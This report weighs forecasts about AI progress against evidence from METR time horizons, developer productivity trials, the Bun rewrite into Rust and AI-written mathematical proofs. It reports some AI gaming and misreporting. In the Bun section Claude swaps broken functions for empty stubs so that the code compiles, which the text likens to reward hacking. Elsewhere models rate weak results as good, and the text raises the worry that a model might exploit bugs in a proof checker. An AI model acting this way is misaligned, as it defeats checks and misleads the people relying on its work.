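Greenblatt tested his view with software he had written to coordinate many copies of a model. He gave it two programming projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. On each, the models seemed to him to do 3 to 12 months of useful work. In the first project, they produced a program that matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked features. In the second, they produced something impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code in both projects was low quality.

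He also gave the models a hard AI research task, which was to improve something that experts had already optimized well. They made as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and slightly more than a week. They mostly tried small adjustments, were poor at finding good ideas, and wasted time waiting for experiments to finish.

The trials are good evidence that models can make useful progress on long projects without constant supervision, but weak evidence for a particular horizon. By his figures, the models did at most about a third of either project, whereas a 50% horizon depends on whether models complete tasks. He estimated the human times himself and has not disclosed the tasks, so nobody else can check his estimates or whether similar programs were in the training data. He also spent one or two hours writing guidance and sometimes had to remind the models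 of priorities or tell them to continue.

Cotra offers Greenblatt some independent support. Both cite a C compiler (a program that turns code in the C language into instructions a computer can run) written almost entirely by Claude, and Cotra thinks horizons on such extremely well-specified work already exceed 100 hours. But she also suggests that many projects of several person-months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a developer could give them to 1,000 copies of a model. Part of the gap Greenblatt describes may therefore reflect how easily software projects divide into short pieces. This matters less to a customer who wants the finished program than to someone using the horizon to predict whether AI can do a year of connected research.

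### Judgement improves more slowly

In the same trials, Greenblatt found that models often make poor choices in cases that aren't straightforward, stop before attempting serious improvements, or rate a result as good when it isn't. These failures were the biggest obstacle when he tried to automate small safety-research projects. The models could still do parts of the projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, partly because they made up for bad choices by being much more thorough than necessary.

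He believes judgement is improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks. He thinks this is because judgement in a subject comes mostly from pre-training or from RL in that subject, and doesn't transfer well to other subjects. He guesses that progress in pre-training is 2 to 3 times slower than AI progress as a whole. This is one person's impression of a quality that is hard to measure, though it fits the weak transfer that Cheng and colleagues found in their training experiments.

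METR has since tried to measure it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November evaluations, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two kinds of task are limited evidence about judgement, but both results agree with Greenblatt's.

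### Several-hour coding and longer engineering tasks

Todd's predictions fare very differently at different success rates. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours and its 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, its curve has a slope of about 0.84 and predicts:

| Length of task for a person | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 h 10 min | 90% |
| 3 h 6 min | 80% |
| 4 h | 76% |
| 8 h | 64% |
| 16 h | 50% |

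At a 50% success rate, models could do several-hour coding tasks about a year before Todd's deadline of February 2027. Opus 4.5 probably reached that level in late 2025, and even the low end of Opus 4.6's interval is above 5 hours. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview only just qualifies, if 3 hours counts as "several", and at 90% it falls well short.

It is harder to establish that models have surpassed humans, because the people METR hired often failed long tasks too. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares models with those people's success rates and finds that Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with them. But METR has acknowledged that the people it hired had weak incentives. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Opus 4.5 matched them only on tasks of up to about 36 minutes. Under that assumption, the analysis expected models to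 reach human level in late 2026 instead of early 2026, which is still within Todd's two years.

The coding prediction therefore looks right for self-contained tasks with automatic checks, when models are compared with a typical professional who is new to the project. The evidence doesn't show that models beat the best engineers, or engineers working on code they know well. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI, that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's.

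A 50% success rate is likely on 8-hour AI engineering tasks and plausible on 16-hour ones, where METR's suite stops being reliable. Mythos Preview could not reach an 80% success rate at either length. If 80% horizons doubled every four months from May 2026, they would pass 8 hours in about October 2026 and 16 hours in about February or March 2027, very close to the deadline. Todd also predicted that AI would outperform human experts, and the RE-Bench scores make this likely for problems with a clear measure of success. Confirming it would require giving experts and a current model the same problems and the same 8 or 16 hours.

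## What happens in real software and AI research work

METR's timed tasks come with full instructions, and a program marks most of the results. Employed engineers also have to find out what a customer wants, fit their changes into code that other people maintain, and get colleagues to accept them. The closest thing to a controlled test of AI in that setting compares developers' work with and without AI. This measures how much AI helps an engineer, which is easier than replacing one. But an AI that had surpassed engineers at the whole job ought to make a very large difference.

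### Two randomized trials

In the first such trial, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks, then decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts 38%.

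That trial began the month Todd published his essay, and the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown result is now out of date. The mistaken forecasts are still relevant because much of the later evidence is people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
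|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from \$150 an hour to \$50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

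Holding back tasks like these can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours unaided, and AI cuts seven of them to 9 hours and the other three to 2. Across all ten, AI cuts the total time by 31%. If the developer withholds those three, the measured saving falls to 10%.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. AI very likely sped up experienced developers by early 2026, but the trial provides little evidence of how much.

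### A company that tried to double its output

The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from a non-randomized study of a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to shared code, which colleagues usually review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

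Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of that rise came from AI, the researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record, and with colleagues in the same month. In their preferred model, the number of pull requests $y_{it}$ by developer $i$ in month $t$ follows

$$\log y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta_1\,\text{Adopted}_{it} + \beta\,\log(1 + \text{CumAI}_{i,t-1}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

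Here $\alpha_i$ is the developer's usual level and $\delta_t$ is the effect of anything that affected everyone that month. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer uses AI, CumAI is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the month before, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise. The estimates are 0.11 for $\beta_1$ and 0.025 for $\beta$. The paper's figures imply that a typical user had accumulated roughly 60,000 lines by April 2026, and the logarithm of 60,000 is about 11. The predicted gain is therefore $0.11 + 0.025 \times 11 \approx 0.38$ in logarithms, or a factor of $e^{0.38} \approx 1.46$.

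He and colleagues' main estimate is 1.46 times. It could be too low, because the model attributes anything that helped everyone at once to the passage of time, and that may include indirect effects of AI. It could also be too high, because productive developers accumulate AI-written lines faster. Other methods put the average effect of adopting AI between 14% and 42%, and one of these estimates is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

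People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Within the codebase, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. This difference may help explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, if the developers' projects were mostly mature.

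The researchers also tried to measure how much each new Claude model contributed. As a check, they added a fake release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and the fake release appeared to help as much as the real ones. So the study can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of growing use, and it is not evidence that reinforcement learning caused the gain.

### Who reads the code

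The number of pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. He and colleagues found that the company closed the gap mainly with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
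| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

Code quality showed no sharp drop. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these short-term measures would miss a design that makes next year's work harder, and a reviewer who no longer reads the code is less likely to notice a fault that needs reversing.

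The pattern is milder among open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for traceably AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests a few very prolific contributors account for it.

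The company is also close to a best case. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and by April 2026 one of them, Claude Code, cost \$856 per developer per month. He and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further down the chain, from lines of code to finished releases. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. These are the combined effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

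| Output | Level after adopting AI, with no AI as 1 |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Excluding agents that work alone, coding rose by about 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases. The usual summary of these results, that a 180% rise in coding produced a 30% rise in releases, includes those agents and so slightly exaggerates the contrast. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for these agents because they can't release software.

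Demirer and colleagues think that human work at the later stages absorbs most of the difference. Someone still has to review the changes, test the product and decide when to release it. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A single stage with that elasticity, and with equal weights chosen for illustration, looks like this:

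$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

$X$ is the code that reaches the stage, $H$ is human effort there, and both start at 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

The model estimates the size of the bottleneck but doesn't prove that human work causes it. Some of the gap may come from how output is measured. AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same feature, so 17 times as much code represents less than 17 times as much work. Counting releases would also miss the doubled output of a team that still releases once a month but puts twice as much into each release.

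The figures from app stores are harder to dismiss. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four stores they studied, and a larger share of the apps had almost no users. Either the additional apps are poor or people take time to discover them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may be where AI helps most.

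An earlier measurement found an even weaker link between AI-written code and output. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was writing 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

The averages hide some extraordinary projects. The best documented is the conversion of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes it in detail. Sumner created Bun and used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for the conversion. He had an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, but much of what he describes is in public code.

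Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and a long history of memory errors, such as using a piece of memory after releasing it. Zig programmers have to manage memory by hand, while Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner chose to convert all the code to Rust at once, keep its structure, and leave improvements for later.

He and Claude spent about three hours discussing how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other copies of Claude worked out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory. He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewing copies saw only the changes and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

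When Sumner ran this on all the files, the copies began overwriting one another's work within about two minutes. He banned the commands that caused this and divided 64 copies among four working folders. At its peak, the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked yet.

The first attempts to compile the new code revealed about 16,000 errors. Sumner had asked Claude to make everything compile, and it began replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders, which compile but don't do the functions' work. He told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. This resembles reward hacking, but it happened during use rather than training, and a person was watching.

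Claude then worked through Bun's tests. Two days after the first full run, 23 test files were failing, down from 972. On the eleventh day, every test passed on all six versions of Bun, which are for different operating systems and processors, and Sumner merged the new code. He reports that nobody had skipped or deleted a test. The computation would have cost about \$165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

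The tests made this possible. They contain 1.39 million checks on one Linux system, and they are written in TypeScript, so they work whichever language Bun itself uses. The old program also defined almost everything the new one should do. A large commercial project is unlikely to offer a task that is easier to verify, and Bun's developers had already spent years building the tests for other reasons. A team designing a new product would not have a finished version to copy or such an extensive set of tests.

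Even these tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known ones that the conversion introduced, all since repaired. In one, the old code added a file to a list inside a check that always ran. The Rust version looked nearly identical, but Rust removes that kind of check from finished releases, so the file was never added there. The fault didn't appear in the developers' own test builds.

The 11 days also ended with the code merged but not released. When Sumner published his account eight weeks later, the new Bun had been through 11 rounds of security review and fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version, but it was still available only as a preview. Anthropic had already been including it in Claude Code since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own copy.

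### What the AI companies report about themselves

Todd thought AI research was close to ideal for reinforcement learning. AI companies have the best view of whether AI can do that research, but they also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that AI is speeding up the company's work but can't yet design and build its own successor unaided. According to Fortune (2026), it also says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude's share in February 2025 in the low single digits.

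Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end, but output had at most roughly doubled. Even if engineers wrote code eight times as fast, and writing code had taken half their time, they would do the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast ($1/(0.5 + 0.5/8)$). That fits Anthropic's finding that the pace of its progress had not doubled for a sustained period.

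In September 2026 Anthropic published a more relevant measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. But Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and Claude can lead a piece of work without choosing it or judging whether it was worth doing.

In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours still needed a person to intervene. A success rate that includes those tasks measures a person and an AI working together, so it can't be compared with METR's time horizons, which measure the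 model working alone.

Epoch AI did a partial outside check using the public code for OpenAI's programming tool Codex. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure. However, the estimates come from AI models and count the effort needed to reproduce a change even if the change wasn't useful.

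*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports the most direct test of research ability. The team gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors reviewed and rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

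Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and researchers may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. Stronger models have also appeared since. Still, the agents failed where Barnett and Greenblatt would have expected. They could build and run the experiments, which a computer can largely check, but they didn't produce research that experts in the subject would accept.

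### Doing the tasks and doing the job

Todd predicted that AI would beat people at tasks, and he expected AI that could do most knowledge work to take longer, so modest gains at work are consistent with his forecast. They also show that success on set tasks is a weak guide to performance in a whole job. By late 2025, models could probably complete half of METR's several-hour tasks, yet the clearest gain in a favourable company was about 1.5 times as many pull requests per developer. But on Bun, where nearly the whole job consisted of checkable tasks, one engineer with AI did in 11 days what he thought would take three people a year.

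Ordinary jobs may show so much less because companies haven't yet reorganised. He and colleagues found that the effect of adopting AI grew from 1.5 times after three months to 2 times after nine. The firm also handed much of its reviewing to AI without an obvious fall in quality, so some of the human reading may have been unnecessary. On this view, output would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving.

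The other possibility is that people remain the bottleneck because models are still worse at deciding what to build, noticing that a result is misleading, and knowing when work is good enough. The frequent interventions at OpenAI, the two rejected papers and the corrections Sumner had to make all support this explanation. Reorganising a company wouldn't remove that limit, and reinforcement learning may remove it only slowly, because no test suite can score those decisions. Both explanations are probably partly right, though the first seems to fit routine software better and the second research.

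## What AI systems have contributed to mathematics and natural science

Researchers had to read the agents' two machine-learning papers before rejecting them, and expert reading is too slow and expensive to score millions of training attempts. In mathematics, a program can check whether a finished proof is valid, so AI should have advanced furthest there if the argument for automatically checked practice is right. The FrontierMath scores showed that models can already answer researcher-level questions with known answers. But scientists also prove claims that nobody has proved before, choose which questions to ask, and establish facts by experiment.

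### What Lean checks and what it doesn't

Lean, the proof assistant that AlphaProof used, checks proofs with a small part of its code called the kernel, which applies basic rules of logic. Like any software, the kernel can have bugs. Programmers have therefore written versions of it in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

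In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports a short spike in bug discoveries but says he had not seen a model try to exploit a bug unless asked to. He wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

With AI-written code, a wrong statement is now probably a bigger risk than a wrong proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is about the equation $a^n + b^n = c^n$, which has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. Someone might write it in Lean as

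$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean will therefore reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a valid proof that doesn't establish the intended result.

An expert can read a two-line statement at a glance, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof. The formal statement relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, an important part of these definitions.

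Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem matters, or whether a written paper makes the same argument as the code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument for the true claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The argument factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. They asked for the same argument in Lean, and Astra returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Someone who knew only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

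### Sixty-eight open problems at \$300 each

Companies usually announce the problems their models solve and say little about the ones they don't. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test whose problems are chosen in advance. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a catalogue of the many hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed. Of the 652 still open in August 2026, Bloom chose for the test the 68 he considered most significant and difficult. He included a problem only if a person's solution to it would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

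Each model got one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a budget of \$300, a limit of 72 hours, and access to an offline collection of mathematics papers. To solve a problem, it had to produce a proof or disproof that passed Lean's checks. Astra solved 2 problems, and the four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Epoch AI then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different software around it. It solved three more:

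| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | \$405 and \$1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | \$47 to \$271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | \$154 to \$249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | \$363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | \$617 |

A few hundred dollars is cheap for a publishable theorem, but that figure leaves out Astra's 172 failed attempts at the other 63 problems. Those attempts are part of the cost because nobody knew beforehand which problems Astra could solve. All the attempts together cost more than \$220,000, or about \$44,000 per solved problem.

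The score of 3% probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model may find a proof and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. An OpenAI model's earlier proof settling another Erdős problem, on unit distances, took 18 written pages and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Chance also affects the score. If Astra solves a problem one time in three, it has a 30% chance of failing three times in a row, so it may be able to solve a few of the remaining 63.

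These five solutions are the clearest evidence for Todd's most tentative prediction, that AI would produce the first solutions to problems people had failed to solve. Epoch AI published the failures along with the successes, about five months before Todd's two-year forecast period ended. But it tested a finished model, so the result doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### Navier–Stokes

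The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can become infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth \$1 million. Under the official problem statement, there are four ways to win the prize, two of which allow an outside force to push the fluid.

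On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). An unreleased model had written a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest. OpenAI published the proof with a Lean version. The proof left open whether solutions can break down without a force.

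According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had the model try all six Millennium problems that were still open, and one of its researchers said they hadn't expected it to solve any. Up to 10,000 copies of the model worked on Navier–Stokes for about 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) relays an estimate that this work would have cost a customer about \$22 million, roughly 73,000 times Epoch AI's budget for an Erdős problem.

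Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time with the review. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. As of 20 September, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* had found no announcement that anyone outside OpenAI had audited the Lean code and confirmed that it states Clay's versions of the problem.

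In October, Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the code and found that they don't match. One step of the proof solves an equation with a given source $F$ and needs a limit on how rough the solution, $N^{-1}F$, can be:

$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The notation $\|F\|_{C^m}$ means the largest value that $F$ or any of its first $m$ derivatives takes. To control $m$ derivatives of the solution, the paper uses $m+4$ derivatives of the source, while the Lean code uses $m+5$. The code therefore proves a weaker estimate and doesn't confirm the paper's lemma. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument.

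This discrepancy in the lemma probably doesn't threaten the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. But the written paper, which is the version people would learn from, still needs ordinary review. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, so it has little bearing on any particular paper. When they asked Astra to look for discrepancies in the lemma, it found this one in under four minutes.

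The result's independence is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before they released it, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Even without such help, the model had a lot of human work to start from. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

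### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the papers form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. If each group settles one problem and all the results are correct, the model solved about 9% of the problems it tried. The average result took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro.

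Giving the number of problems was an improvement. In August, OpenAI had announced ten results that it said cost under \$2,000 each, but Willison pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent \$2,000 on without success. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade.

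Fewer than half of the 722 papers came with any Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that did, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything. On 12 November Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers nobody had yet systematically checked that the Lean statement was the right one and that the code compiled, though he had no reason to think such checks would fail.

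People have to check the papers without code by reading them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated one argument and a construction that two other papers used. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI also corrected or clarified 14 others, and a company representative said it had published about half of the results without full verification. Because nobody had checked all 722 papers, the three withdrawals don't show that the error rate is low.

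International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most famous claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. Mathematicians had confirmed neither when the papers were released, and OpenAI's outside advisory group did not endorse the findings. The collection is best regarded as several hundred plausible claims, a minority of which have some formal support.

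### The Riemann hypothesis

The most thoroughly checked result came six weeks later. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied what is now called the zeta function, which equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. He conjectured that these other points all have a real part of one half. If he was right, the number of primes below any given value stays as close as possible to the formula that estimates it.

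On 20 November Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note in which he said that he and Claude had found a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the statement, because it was part of Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
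- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers accepted the proof, including con-leche.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his own record of the checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that he confirmed the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. So the truth of the Riemann hypothesis is about as certain as formal checking can make it. The hypothesis also implies a claim from OpenAI's October papers, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, so that claim now holds whether or not OpenAI's own argument is sound.

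Clay still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians before it considers a prize. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that no person had read the whole argument. Alpöge said that his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages, which he had not released.

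He also described the proof as joint work. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". That suggests the model made the decisive steps at the end, but it doesn't establish what Claude could have done without him.

Other large claims from the same weeks have much less support:

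| Claim | Announced by | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| The Kakeya conjecture, about rotating a needle in as little space as possible, holds in every dimension | OpenAI, 26 October | The model's output |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain problem, is false | OpenAI, 26 October | The model's output |
| Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists as consistent mathematics | OpenAI, 26 October | At first nothing; later the Lean code, but not the 1,147-page proof |
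| A fluid can break down with no outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November | A 79-page paper, without a data file that a key step needs |

OpenAI said that it had proved the existence part of another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that Clay's official description specifically excludes the weak kind of existence that the Lean code establishes, unless further work proves more about the theory. If so, the proof that Lean checked is correct but doesn't answer the prize question, and OpenAI's claim is misleading.

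### Barnett's forecast about arbitrary theorems

Barnett predicted that AI would surpass top mathematicians by the end of 2027. His test is average accuracy on arbitrary statements, so a few spectacular successes are very weak evidence that he was right, even when one of them is resolving the Riemann hypothesis, which top mathematicians had failed to do in 167 years.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving each problem on a list of 4,000. The chance that it solves at least one is $1 - 0.999^{4000}$, or about 98%. A company with such a model would almost certainly have a breakthrough to announce, even though the model fails 99.9% of the time. No mathematician can seriously attempt 4,000 open problems, so a person with a much higher success rate might never solve a famous one. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* accordingly calls AI's contributions to research an existence proof, which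 leaves several other questions open.

Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems doesn't refute Barnett either. Bloom chose those problems because they were hard, and no mathematician would be likely to solve many of them in a month. Most arbitrary statements would be easier. Since the test rewards breadth, an AI could pass it without solving anything famous, and current models may well be able to pass it already.

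A trial could settle the matter. The organizers would draw perhaps 100 statements at random from the theorems and lemmas of papers not yet published, across all branches of mathematics. They would replace about half with false versions, so that nobody could assume a statement was true, and experts would check each Lean translation. The AI would get 30 days per statement with no help. Mathematicians would submit written proofs, since having to use Lean would handicap them, and specialists would judge those proofs without knowing who wrote them.

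The human side of the test is difficult because one mathematician would need more than eight years to spend 30 days on each of 100 statements. The organizers could instead give each statement to a different specialist in its branch. As a group, these specialists should do at least as well as any one person could across all branches, so an AI that beat them would clearly pass Barnett's test. If the AI solved 60 statements and the specialists 40, the gap would be about three times the standard error, too large to attribute to chance. An AI that lost to the specialists might still beat every individual, so a loss would leave the forecast undecided.

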